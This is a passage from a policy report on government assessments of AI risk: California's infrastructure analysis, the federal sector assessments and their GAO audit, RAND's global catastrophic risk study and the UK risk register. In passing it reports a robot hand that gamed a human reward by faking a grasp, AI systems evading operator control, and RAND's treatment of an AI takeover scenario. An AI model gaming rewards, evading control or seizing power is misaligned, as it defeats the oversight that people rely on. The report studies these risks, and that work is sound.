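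The California Governor's Office's next major announcement on the subject, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), describes a program within the same Cybersecurity Integration Center that received the 2023 assignment. The program will use AI to find software flaws and respond to attacks, and will offer similar defenses to infrastructure operators. The announcement lists earlier steps at length, including SB 53 and a cybersecurity roadmap, but does not mention SB 896 or the assessments of energy, water and communications. Press offices usually take credit for finished work, so the omission is slight evidence that the assessments were not completed. But the program may be based on their secret findings, and an outsider could not tell.

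None of these pages contains the analysis, the public recommendations that the order invited or the annual summary. Cal OES may still have met its deadlines by briefing the governor in March 2024 and writing to legislators every year since. The clerk's other monthly lists are the obvious place to look for a summary, but not finding one there would not prove that Cal OES never sent one.

### Secrecy or publication

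A good analysis of weaknesses in the power grid would help anyone who wanted to attack it. If Cal OES found that 12 substations ran the same flawed software, publishing the list would help attackers choose targets. In its August 2026 announcement, the California Governor's Office gave an example of the threat to infrastructure, citing a federal warning about a suspected Iran-linked operation that affected more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota.

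Secrecy also makes companies more willing to tell the state about their weak points. Cal OES relied largely on voluntary cooperation, since the 2023 order could not compel companies to share information. (SB 53 has since required the largest developers to report certain safety incidents to the state.) If part of the analysis draws on classified federal intelligence, the governor cannot declassify that part.

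These are good reasons to withhold the names of substations, but much weaker reasons to withhold the analysis's date, the sectors it covers or its method. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that Cal OES finished its water assessment in 2025, and if it had not, disclosing that would let legislators ask why.

California's reporting on everyday harms shows that outsiders can use even a simple count to check the state's claims. State law requires a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated systems that agencies use to make or support decisions about people, and the results go to two legislative committees. Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, reported that the state had found six such systems, including some it had failed to report a year earlier, when its count was zero. Because the first count was public, a reporter could compare it with the second.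 If Cal OES told the governor in a classified briefing that no power plant was at risk, outsiders could not check that claim.

A classified briefing is also of little use to a small water district, which may not employ anyone with a security clearance. Many local governments used to get free threat warnings from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, but its federal funding ended in late 2025 and it is moving to paid services, according to the August 2026 announcement. A public list of precautions would be more useful to a district that cannot pay for those services than a classified analysis it cannot access.

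These officials have also published reports on a sensitive subject before. The Cybersecurity Integration Center's reports on school cybersecurity appear on Cal OES's public list for both 2024 and 2025, even though attackers target schools too. A public version of the infrastructure analysis could follow the same approach. For instance, without naming any plants, it might describe tests of whether AI models could write working attack code for common pump controllers, and recommend that operators disconnect those controllers from the internet.

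The 2023 order was a reasonable compromise that provided for a secret briefing for the governor and public recommendations where possible. SB 896 kept the governor's access and gave legislators a summary, but made no provision for informing the public. The Act does not stop Cal OES from publishing recommendations, or a legislator from releasing a summary that contains no classified information.

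## The federal sector assessments of 2024 and their audit

Less than eight weeks after Governor Newsom ordered California's energy analysis, President Biden ordered similar work nationwide. Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 required federal agencies to assess AI in every critical infrastructure sector each year. It also required a separate study of AI and weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders know much more about the federal sector assessments than about California's, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read all 17. GAO's audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that none of them measured both how much harm an event would do and how likely it was.

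### What the order required

These were the order's main duties on infrastructure and weapons. Except in the last row, the deadlines run from the day Biden signed.

| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of AI in each infrastructure sector | Agencies with authority over critical infrastructure | 90 days, then at least yearly |
| Commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies | Department of Defense | 120 days |
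| Publish advice for financial institutions on AI-specific cyber risks | Treasury | 150 days |
| Issue safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators | Department of Homeland Security | 180 days |
| Study AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Department of Homeland Security | 180 days |
| Take steps to make the guidelines mandatory | National security adviser and budget director, coordinating other agencies | 240 days after the guidelines |

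The infrastructure tasks were to be done in sequence. Agencies would assess the risks, Homeland Security would turn the findings into guidelines, and regulators would make at least some of the guidelines binding. The first deadline was January 29, 2024.

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, from dams to financial services. Each has at least one sector risk management agency, a federal agency responsible for its security, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Nine departments and agencies fill these roles. They submitted 17 assessments because election infrastructure, a subsector of government facilities, got its own.

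The White House text required the agencies to assess "potential risks related to the use of AI" in their sectors, including ways deploying AI might expose systems to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks". The wording emphasizes what operators do with AI. It clearly covers a power company that installs a faulty AI controller, but it is less clear that a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack on the company is "using AI in" the energy sector.

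In other respects the scope was wide. The order defined AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set, so it covered much more than the generative AI in Newsom's order. It also set no minimum level of harm, which let agencies include a billing error as well as a regional blackout. The order could not bind the independent regulators, so it only invited them to contribute. Some did, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

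For the narrower weapons study, Homeland Security had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, especially biological ones, and how AI could help counter them. It had to consult AI companies and outside model testers, among others. Its report to the president had to identify the types of AI model that might present these risks and recommend ways to regulate or oversee them.

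Neither duty mentioned a model that escapes human control, although the order's own definition of a dangerous model did.

### From the template to the guidelines

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinated the sector assessments. It held a workshop for the other agencies on November 6, 2023, and in December sent them a guide to risk categories and a template with sections for each agency's method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks and the possible remedies. That left the agencies about eight weeks at most to fill in the template.

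CISA's guide sorted the risks into three categories. The examples here apply those categories to the invented county from earlier, where an AI system runs the water pumps.

- **Attacks using AI.** An attacker uses AI to plan, improve or scale up a physical attack or a cyberattack. A language model might write a convincing email that tricks a pump operator into revealing a password.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** An attacker manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure. Someone might feed the pump controller false readings so that it drains a reservoir.
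- **Failures in AI design and implementation.** Nobody attacks, but poor planning or execution makes the system malfunction. The controller might misjudge demand in a heat wave because its developers trained it only on mild summers.

The first category includes attackers' own use of AI, which settled the doubt about the order's wording. The third covers "unintended behavior", so an agency worried about loss of control could have listed it there, alongside ordinary software faults. The two need different remedies, though. An operator can switch off a controller that misjudges demand but may be unable to switch off a system that evades its operator's control.

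The agencies then consulted industry, mostly through sector coordinating councils, the private bodies that represent companies in each sector. Of the 18 councils that answered GAO's questions, 17 said their agency had asked for their views on AI risks.

The agencies' answers describe an early stage of AI adoption. The agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, most commonly involving predictive AI. The sectors had adopted AI mainly for work that was already partly automated, and less for more complex or uncertain tasks such as forecasting, optimization and simulation. The agencies also consistently said that adversaries could use AI to improve their existing cyberattack methods. They proposed both standard security practices, such as planning the response to incidents and checking suppliers, and remedies specific to AI, such as validating models and data and having people monitor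 automated processes.

The energy sector's assessment is partly public. The Department of Energy released a summary on April 29, 2024, which it announced in *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). California kept its analysis of the same sector secret, but the federal example suggests that at least a summary can be safe to publish.

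CISA combined the sector assessments into a cross-sector analysis, and Homeland Security based its April 2024 guidelines partly on that analysis. The guidelines adapt a four-part framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Owners and operators should *govern* AI risk by making someone responsible for it, *map* where they use AI and what could go wrong, *measure* the risks by repeatable methods, and *manage* them by acting on the most important first. The county would therefore have to estimate for itself how likely its pumps were to fail. The federal agencies had given it little help with this, because CISA had not asked them to estimate likelihood in its template.

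### What the auditors checked

GAO began its audit in February 2024, within weeks of the agencies' deadline. It listed six activities that a sound risk assessment should include, based on federal guidance such as NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment. Experts inside and outside GAO, including some at Homeland Security, reviewed the list. The auditors then rated whether each assessment addressed each activity fully, partially or not at all. They rated an activity as partially addressed even if the assessment covered just one element of it.

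| Activity | Fully addressed | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 of 17 | 2 partially |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identified potential risks | 0 of 17 | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both harm and probability |
| Identified remedies | 16 of 17 | 1 not at all |
| Matched remedies to risks | 0 of 17 | 7 partially, 10 not at all |

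To identify a risk fully, an agency had to cover the threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact. Most assessments covered all of these except likelihood. Only one gave any likelihood, and it must have been missing something else, since no assessment got full marks for identifying risks.

The audit uses "likelihood" in two senses. For identifying risks, it means the chance that a particular threat can exploit a particular weakness. For evaluating the level of risk, it means the chance that the event happens. In the earlier pump example, the chance of an attack was 20% a year and the chance that it would succeed was 10%. The first sense gives 10%, while the second gives 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% a year. An agency that supplied only the 10% figure would not know how often to expect a failure.

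Without likelihoods, a reader cannot tell which risks deserve money first. Suppose an assessment listed two ways to disable the pumps, each causing $50 million of damage. If one has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year and the other 1 in 2,000, the expected annual losses are $2.5 million and $25,000. They would look equally serious in a list that gave only the damage. A reader of that list also could not tell a tail risk from a severe event that happens every few years.

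Nearly every assessment proposed remedies. One recommended backup systems and kill switches for use if an attacker compromised an AI system. But most assessments did not connect their remedies to particular risks. One described risks from using AI to run communications networks and said there were "multiple strategies" for keeping such networks reliable, without naming any.

These marks measure completeness and are weak evidence of whether an assessment was right. An agency that invented a probability could have scored better than one that admitted it had no basis for an estimate. Because the findings might be sensitive, GAO did not say which sector received which marks, so a water company, for example, cannot tell from the audit whether its sector's assessment was the one that identified no risks.

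The order called for agencies to assess "potential risks" and consider ways of reducing them, but it did not ask for probabilities. All nine agencies delivered what they had to, so the audit is best read as a comparison with good practice, not as evidence that any agency disobeyed the order.

### Why the assessments fell short

The auditors reported three causes. The agencies said 90 days was too short. Most also said that AI was changing too fast and that they had too little data on its uses and risks in their sectors. The third cause was that Homeland Security had not asked for likelihood, the level of risk or remedies matched to risks in its guidance.

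The marks suggest that the guidance was the main cause. At least 15 of the 17 assessments got full marks on the items in the template (method, uses and remedies), but none did on the items it left out. A short deadline alone would probably have produced more uneven results, with agencies running out of time on different parts.

A lack of data could also explain part of this pattern, since likelihood is the hardest item to estimate for a new technology. (A later section covers ways to estimate it.) But it doesn't explain well why the agencies failed to match remedies to risks, because an agency can write that disconnecting the pumps from the internet protects them against remote intruders without any historical record. GAO suggested that the agencies failed to match remedies because they had not yet evaluated the level of risk. That would explain why they couldn't rank the remedies, but not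 why they didn't say which risk each one addressed.

CISA's own role makes it harder to assign blame. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* lists eight sectors, including dams, communications and nuclear facilities, plus the elections subsector, for which the agency provides specialized expertise and assesses risks. If the division of work was the same in January 2024, CISA not only wrote the incomplete template but also contributed to about half of the assessments. It could then have added likelihoods to its own assessments without waiting for guidance.

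In August 2024 CISA issued an improved template, which had agencies define specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, link remedies to particular uses of AI, and express some aspects of risk as percentages or rankings. The auditors concluded that it still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. Homeland Security's next major document, a November 2024 framework on who should do what to keep AI in infrastructure safe, did not fully address them either. CISA officials told the auditors that the framework covered impact but not likelihood. It kept the three risk categories and, as Government Technology reported, made separate recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators.

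GAO's only recommendation was that Homeland Security quickly fill the remaining gaps in its guidance and share the result with all the sector agencies. The department agreed and promised new guidance by March 31, 2025. The second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, so the complete guidance would have come two months too late even if the department had met its deadline.

### What the weapons study concluded

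Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the study of AI and weapons. The news site MeriTalk reported that the office finished the 24-page study in late April 2024 but didn't make it public until June.

Its central warning, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), is that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making attackers better at devising and carrying out attacks with such weapons. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, said in an interview, GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that AI would lower the barriers to entry "for all actors, including malign actors".

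That claim covers the direction of the change but not how far the barriers fall, which matters a great deal for a tail risk. If AI raised the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen from 1,000 to 1,100, the danger would grow only slightly, but if the number rose to 100,000, governments would need a different kind of defense.

The study was more specific about weaknesses in oversight, and FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists several. AI companies tested their models in different ways and had uneven access to experts on chemical and biological threats. Existing rules on biological and chemical security had known gaps, and the United States had no overarching legal framework for AI research and development. Much of the basic science has both peaceful and harmful uses, so a tester cannot simply block the whole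 subject. Callahan told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

Many of the recommendations followed from these weaknesses. The office proposed that the government:

- write standard test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses"
- set criteria for keeping some data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease, out of public databases on which AI could train
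- create a common framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterward
- train model testers in weapons threats, if they pass background checks or hold security clearances

It also suggested that biological laboratories put an official in charge of the step from digital design to physical material. This would give some protection even if a model's safeguards failed, because a would-be attacker with a good design would still have to make the material.

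The study also identified defensive uses for AI, such as disease surveillance and diagnosis. Defense One (2024) noted that the findings were not enforceable, though the office expected to use them in setting policy. Biden's order had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing models, and several of the proposals built on voluntary commitments AI companies had already made to the White House. Congress would probably have had to pass a law to make outside testing before release a general legal duty.

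### After the revocation

President Trump ended the yearly assessment requirement on January 20, 2025, when he revoked Biden's order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), eleven days before the second round of assessments was due. Agencies could still have submitted finished drafts, but they no longer had to.

The revocation also ended the last planned step, making the guidelines mandatory. The 240-day period for steps toward binding rules, counted from the guidelines' date of April 26, 2024, had ended on December 22, four weeks before Trump took office. That left too little time for an administration to propose a major regulation, take public comments and finish it. Operators could still follow the guidelines voluntarily, and the published weapons study remained available.

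The audit recommendation also outlasted the order, because it concerns the department's guidance and GAO tracks its recommendations until agencies carry them out. As of July 2026 it was still open, with an estimated completion date of March 31, 2027, two years after the date the department first promised.

Homeland Security attributes the delay to another Trump order, issued in March 2025 on state and local preparedness, rather than to the revocation. That order led to a review of federal infrastructure policy, including a 2024 Biden memorandum that made CISA the national coordinator for infrastructure security. The department told the auditors that nobody can develop sector-specific risk assessments until the review of the memorandum is complete. By the department's account, the pause affects assessments of every kind of risk, including AI.

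The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 still requires sector risk management agencies to assess risks to their sectors, and a president cannot revoke that statute. But the duty is general, and an agency could meet it with a report on floods and ransomware that barely mentioned AI. Biden's order had added the requirement to look at AI in particular every year.

The gap matters more because the first round of assessments is now old. In January 2024 the agencies cited predictive AI more often than any other kind, and Homeland Security noted in its guidelines that generative AI might change that in later assessments. By January 2026, agencies that had failed to estimate likelihood the first time would also have had two more years of incidents to learn from.

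Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, reported in July that the department had proposed a replacement for a framework the administration eliminated in 2025. Infrastructure operators had criticized the elimination. Trump's 2026 orders, which a later section covers, put more emphasis on testing AI models. In November, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, found that public discussion of the president's new AI task force had left out CISA, the agency that coordinated the 2024 assessments. Experts warned that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run the infrastructure.

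## The congressional mandate to compare global catastrophic risks

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on December 23, 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers to civilization as a whole, from nuclear war to new technologies, and to estimate both their likelihood and their harm. Auditors later found such estimates missing from the sector assessments that President Biden ordered ten months after the Act became law. Because the Act is a statute, it remained in force after the change of president in 2025.

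### What the Act requires

The Act gives the task jointly to the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must coordinate with 16 other government bodies, including NASA, the Treasury and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The secretary must also consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies.

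The first report to Congress was due by December 23, 2023, and another is due every ten years. Each must contain:

- expert estimates of the combined risk from all causes over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- the same two estimates for each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely
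- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why
- an account of what limits the assessment, with proposals for improving it

The exception for infeasible estimates applies only to individual threats. Read literally, the Act requires a combined estimate even if the department cannot estimate the risk from some of those threats.

Earlier versions of the bill gave the president a more direct role. Records of the U.S. Congress show that the Senate's original text had the president set up an interagency committee that would have included the director of national intelligence. A July 2022 House amendment made the president responsible for the assessment itself (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022). Under the final Act, a cabinet secretary coordinates departments of equal rank and gets no new powers beyond that. The director of national intelligence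 is not on the final list of officials to involve.

### How RAND set up the comparison

Homeland Security and FEMA turned to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the research organization RAND runs for the department. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), came out at the end of October 2024, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). That was about ten months after the statutory deadline.

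The assessment reviewed existing research, all of it unclassified. It narrowed "emerging technologies" to AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics. Its database searches ended in September 2023, so most of the evidence on AI was more than a year old at publication, though the AI chapter cites some later documents.

For every hazard they asked the same questions: how the catastrophe could unfold, what harm it would do, how uncertain the evidence was, how the risk might change in a decade and what anyone could do about it. They counted four kinds of harm:

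- **Mortality**, to the nearest order of magnitude, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
- **Ecosystem instability**, meaning damage to the natural systems on which people depend.
- **Societal instability**, meaning the disruption of economies and governments.
- **Reduced human capability**, meaning a loss of such things as health, social ties and control over one's surroundings.

Willis and colleagues argued that counting deaths was not enough, since an event could kill relatively few people and still bring society to a halt. They also considered a common threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which is 200,000 times the casualty threshold in California's SB 53 and 10,000 times its property-loss threshold. By itself, the threshold would class heart disease and strokes, which kill more than 20 million people a year, as an annual catastrophe.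 Willis and colleagues used it only alongside their other measures. They also counted slow harms, such as AI gradually weakening infrastructure, which SB 53's single-incident rule would probably exclude.

The assessment limits each chapter mainly to a hazard's direct effects because its authors had little confidence in anyone's understanding of the indirect ones. This choice matters a great deal for AI. The authors had high confidence that extinction would be permanent, medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, and low confidence in accounts of how a catastrophe turns into the collapse of civilization. They added that low confidence in an estimate does not mean the event is improbable.

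### Where the authors gave numbers

The assessment has firm figures for the two natural hazards, partial ones for climate change, and only other people's estimates for nuclear war and AI.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About every 100,000 years for an impact that devastates a country; every 10 million for a global one | Geological record and observations of nearby objects | Constant or decreasing |
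| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Clear for past eruptions; limited for timing and global effects | Constant |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Others' estimates for this century, from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks; little for accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
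| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling | "Increasing" in a table, uncertain in the text |

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not making probabilities central. The evidence is thin for several hazards, and they thought that even a structured survey of experts would be inadequate for a risk as new as AI. The hazards also arise in such different ways that ranking them by a single number "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They argued that describing the steps that lead to each catastrophe shows planners where they could intervene.

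Converting the figures to the Act's 30-year horizon gives this argument some support. A supereruption has a chance of about 0.2% in 30 years, and a global asteroid impact about 3 in a million. For nuclear war, the mathematician Martin Hellman's estimate of roughly 1% a year comes to 26% over 30 years, and his range of 0.3% to 3% a year comes to 9% to 60%. The natural hazards would add so little to any combined estimate that it would depend almost entirely on which figures the analyst chose for nuclear war and AI.

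Rough numbers can still be useful for comparing risks. The assessment also lists forecasts of the chance that nuclear war will cause a catastrophe by 2050. Nuclear experts put it at 3.4%, and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, put it at 0.83%. Even the lower figure is about four times the chance of a supereruption over 30 years. Someone dividing a budget would want to know that, but would have to work it out from separate chapters.

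The published assessment also lacks the combined 30-year estimate and the comprehensive list of threats, both of which the Act requires in the report to Congress. RAND's work was only one input to that report, so the department could have supplied both separately.

### What the AI chapter covers

The authors saw AI as different from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. An asteroid hits the ground and a virus makes people ill, but an AI system does damage through something else, such as a weapon, a power grid or a person who trusts its output. The authors therefore treated AI mainly as an amplifier of existing risks, "like pouring gas on a fire".

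The amplification can happen in two ways. A malicious person can use AI to bring about a catastrophe, or an AI system that influences something important can fail or pursue the wrong goal. The assessment's example of a wrong goal is a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by having a human observer reward each apparent success. The robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked to the observer like a grasp.

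The chapter then works through five areas.

**Nuclear war.** In the simplest scenario, a badly designed system inside nuclear command and control sets off a weapon no human meant to use. The authors considered this scenario the least likely. They thought AI was much more likely to contribute to a human mistake, for example if a warning system wrongly reported an incoming strike and a leader retaliated. A government might also trust its sensors and AI to find all of a rival's weapons, and gamble on striking first.

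**Pandemics.** AI could help someone design a pathogen, but the best-known experiment in this part of the chapter concerns chemicals. Researchers changed the goal of a drug-discovery AI system so that it rewarded toxicity, and it generated candidate chemical weapons, including nerve agents. This is only indirect evidence about pandemics, because nerve agents do not spread from person to person. In a more relevant study, a language model suggested a cover story for illicitly acquiring a pandemic agent. Making the material would remain a barrier, according to the same study.

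**Environmental damage.** An AI system that maximizes farm output might speed up deforestation if its goal left out the value of forests. Willis and colleagues judged an AI-driven environmental catastrophe "about as likely as humans causing" one, which they thought was already quite likely. This is hard to use as an estimate of amplification, because if the chance is the same with and without AI, AI has not increased the risk.

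**Social and economic systems.** In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a fault in new trading software. Banks that rely on AI for fast decisions could lose more before anyone could step in. An attacker might also cause power outages by sending fake discount offers that push people to use electricity at peak hours. The authors concluded that whether such a disruption became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected the systems were than on any revolutionary ability of the AI.

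In the human disempowerment scenario, AI would be the main cause of the catastrophe. The argument is that an AI system could become far more capable than people, either by design or by improving itself, and could have goals that harm them. It would then take power and resources away from people, who could neither understand nor resist it. The assessment objected that nobody had shown what such a system would do to cause a catastrophe, and called these scenarios thought exercises rather than "empirical and evidence-based concerns".

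### The next 30 years, and what has changed

Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years. They also found too little evidence to conclude that AI's effect on the other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe in that period. They expected the risk from AI to grow over the next decade as the technology became more capable and more widely used, and how much it grew would depend on safety work and regulation.

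The 30-year conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Finding no compelling evidence for an event is different from finding evidence that it will not happen, especially when the authors described the subject as deeply uncertain. The sources in the footnote are also odd choices. One is an article on AI consciousness, which a system would not need to seize control. The other is a paper on whether sudden jumps in the abilities of language models are a mirage. Judging by their titles, neither appears to forecast the next three decades.

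The chapter itself reports a less reassuring figure from a study of 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. The chapter presents such surveys as evidence of opinion and a reason for more research. That is a fair reading of a small survey, but the chapter does not rely on the 5% figure and barely supports its own conclusion.

Some of the chapter is also out of date. It describes existing AI systems as "narrow", meaning their outputs are relevant to a single kind of mental task, although the previous page calls the models behind chatbots general-purpose. The second description fits today's frontier models. The chapter also cites Biden's 2023 order as a step toward managing the risk, but Trump revoked that order less than three months after the assessment came out.

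In September 2026, RAND published a paper on American strategy for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the summary on the web page of RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible. In the AI chapter two years earlier, RAND had left that subject largely to philosophers. This is evidence that expert opinion has changed, but it does not show how likely a takeover is. Later sections cover RAND's 2026 expert study and the direct tests of AI models, which supply some of the empirical evidence that was scarce in 2023.

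### Is AI an amplifier or a hazard of its own?

Treating AI as an amplifier makes part of the problem easier. Researchers have studied the consequences of nuclear war for decades, and those consequences are much the same whether or not a faulty AI warning started the war. An analyst can borrow that work and estimate only how much AI changes the chance of war. The authors noted that AI might also speed up vaccine development or help astronomers find dangerous asteroids, so on balance it could reduce some hazards.

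The approach also makes it easy to count the same risk twice. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year without AI and 1.2% with it. A nuclear chapter would correctly report 1.2%, and an AI chapter would correctly report that AI adds 0.2%. Anyone who added the two figures would get 1.4%, although the total risk is 1.2%.

Willis and colleagues did not add the risks together, so they could not make this mistake in their arithmetic. But a milder version of it may affect their finding that global catastrophic risk is rising overall. In their table of trends, they attribute the increase in pandemic risk partly to a growing capability for bioterrorism, and the increase in AI risk to advancing technology. To the extent that AI is making bioterrorism easier, the same development appears in two rows.

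Dividing the assessment into separate chapters can also leave a risk out of the estimates. The nuclear chapter mentions AI only briefly and lists nuclear estimates without breaking them down by cause. The AI chapter describes several routes to nuclear war but doesn't estimate how much they add to the risk. In the invented example, the missing number would be the 0.2%, the one a policymaker concerned with AI most needs.

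*Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) proposes bringing research on the different risks together, which is one way around both problems. An analyst could then trace a path from a faulty warning system to a nuclear war and count it once. This analysis would be harder to do, and it would need the same uncertain estimates. A ranking is possible without it, though. A study summarized in PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* compared AI with pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar flares. It rated AI the hardest of the four to predict, but still most likely the greatest risk.

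Treating AI as an amplifier fits awkwardly with RAND's method, which concentrated on direct effects. By RAND's account AI has hardly any, so the method probably made AI look less dangerous next to an asteroid than a study of indirect effects would have. The lack of a physical effect is also a weak reason to treat AI as secondary, since a hostile government also acts through soldiers and weapons, and nobody would call it a mere amplifier of war.

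The assessment is least consistent on recovery. For every other hazard, it lists ways to respond after a disaster, such as stockpiling food for a nuclear war or developing treatments faster in a pandemic. For AI, it says response and recovery are "not applicable" because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. But if AI mostly makes familiar disasters more likely, the same responses still apply. For example, patients in a pandemic would need the same treatment whether or not a chatbot helped an attacker cause it.

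### The strategy and the exercise

The Act's response provisions, published on govinfo, require the Department of Homeland Security to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans. The strategy must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, work with states and charities, and get help from allies. It must also encourage people to prepare so that they do not depend on government relief.

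The planners have to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, possibly including power, water, communications and hospitals. They also have to assume that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions do not depend on the cause of the catastrophe, so the strategy could be used after an AI-enabled cyberattack as well as after a volcanic eruption.

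Once Homeland Security adds the strategy to the plans, FEMA has a year to test it in a national exercise. The department must then report the results to Congress within a year after the exercise. But the strategy itself has no deadline, so neither of the later deadlines begins to run until the department finishes it.

It is unclear whether the department has completed the strategy or FEMA has held the exercise. In October 2024, Willis and colleagues described their assessment as a foundation for meeting the Act's other requirements, which suggests that the work was still to come.

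FEMA's earlier national exercises do not meet the Act's requirement because they predate the strategy that the required exercise is supposed to test. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* lists a hurricane exercise in 2018, a cybersecurity exercise in 2020 that FEMA mostly canceled because of COVID-19, and a Pacific Northwest earthquake exercise in 2022. A separate law requires FEMA to hold national exercises at least every two years, so the agency could test the strategy in one of those without setting up a new program.

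## National risk registers and the place of AI in them

A national risk register is a government's ranked list of serious risks to the country. Britain has published one since 2008, according to Tech Monitor. British officials score risks separately for likelihood and impact, then plot them on one chart, whereas RAND's researchers declined to rank hazards by a single number. AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, but without a score. It now affects the scores of other risks but still does not seem to have its own score.

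The UK Government published the *National Risk Register 2026*, the latest edition, on July 14, 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and omits some highly sensitive risks, so an AI scenario could appear in the classified version but not in the public one.

### How a hazard becomes a score

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department. The owner first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the event that planners still consider plausible. For a pandemic, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a scenario in which half the population falls ill. The scenario gives hospitals and councils a specific scale of disaster to prepare for, but it is not a forecast.

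The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Officials use data and modeling for accidents, while for attacks they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

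Officials assess impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behavior, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences carry the most weight in the overall score. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the results, and officials rate their confidence in those results.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
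|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The figures for deaths and costs come from the 2025 edition. They probably did not change in the 2026 edition, since Infosecurity Magazine's article on it, *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, gives the same limits for a moderate impact.

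On the British scale, an event that just meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophe is only moderate. 51 deaths would score 3, and so would a loss just over $1 billion, which is less than £1 billion. RAND considered a threshold of 10 million deaths, which is 10,000 times the British threshold for a catastrophe. The top British band has no upper limit, so an event that kills 1,500 people gets the same score as one that kills 1.5 million, which makes the matrix a poor tool for comparing the worst tail risks.

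The different periods also make some comparisons misleading. An attack with a 12% chance of happening in two years scores 4 for likelihood. If the danger stayed constant, the chance over five years would be about 27%, which would score 5. When an attack and a flood have the same likelihood score, the attack is usually more likely in any given year.

### Where AI appears

British officials class AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem, such as climate change, that gradually harms the economy, security or way of life. They separate chronic risks from acute ones, which are distinct events, such as floods, that may need an emergency response. The 2025 register mentions that AI could increase misinformation or, if the country handles it badly, reduce economic competitiveness, but gives AI no score.

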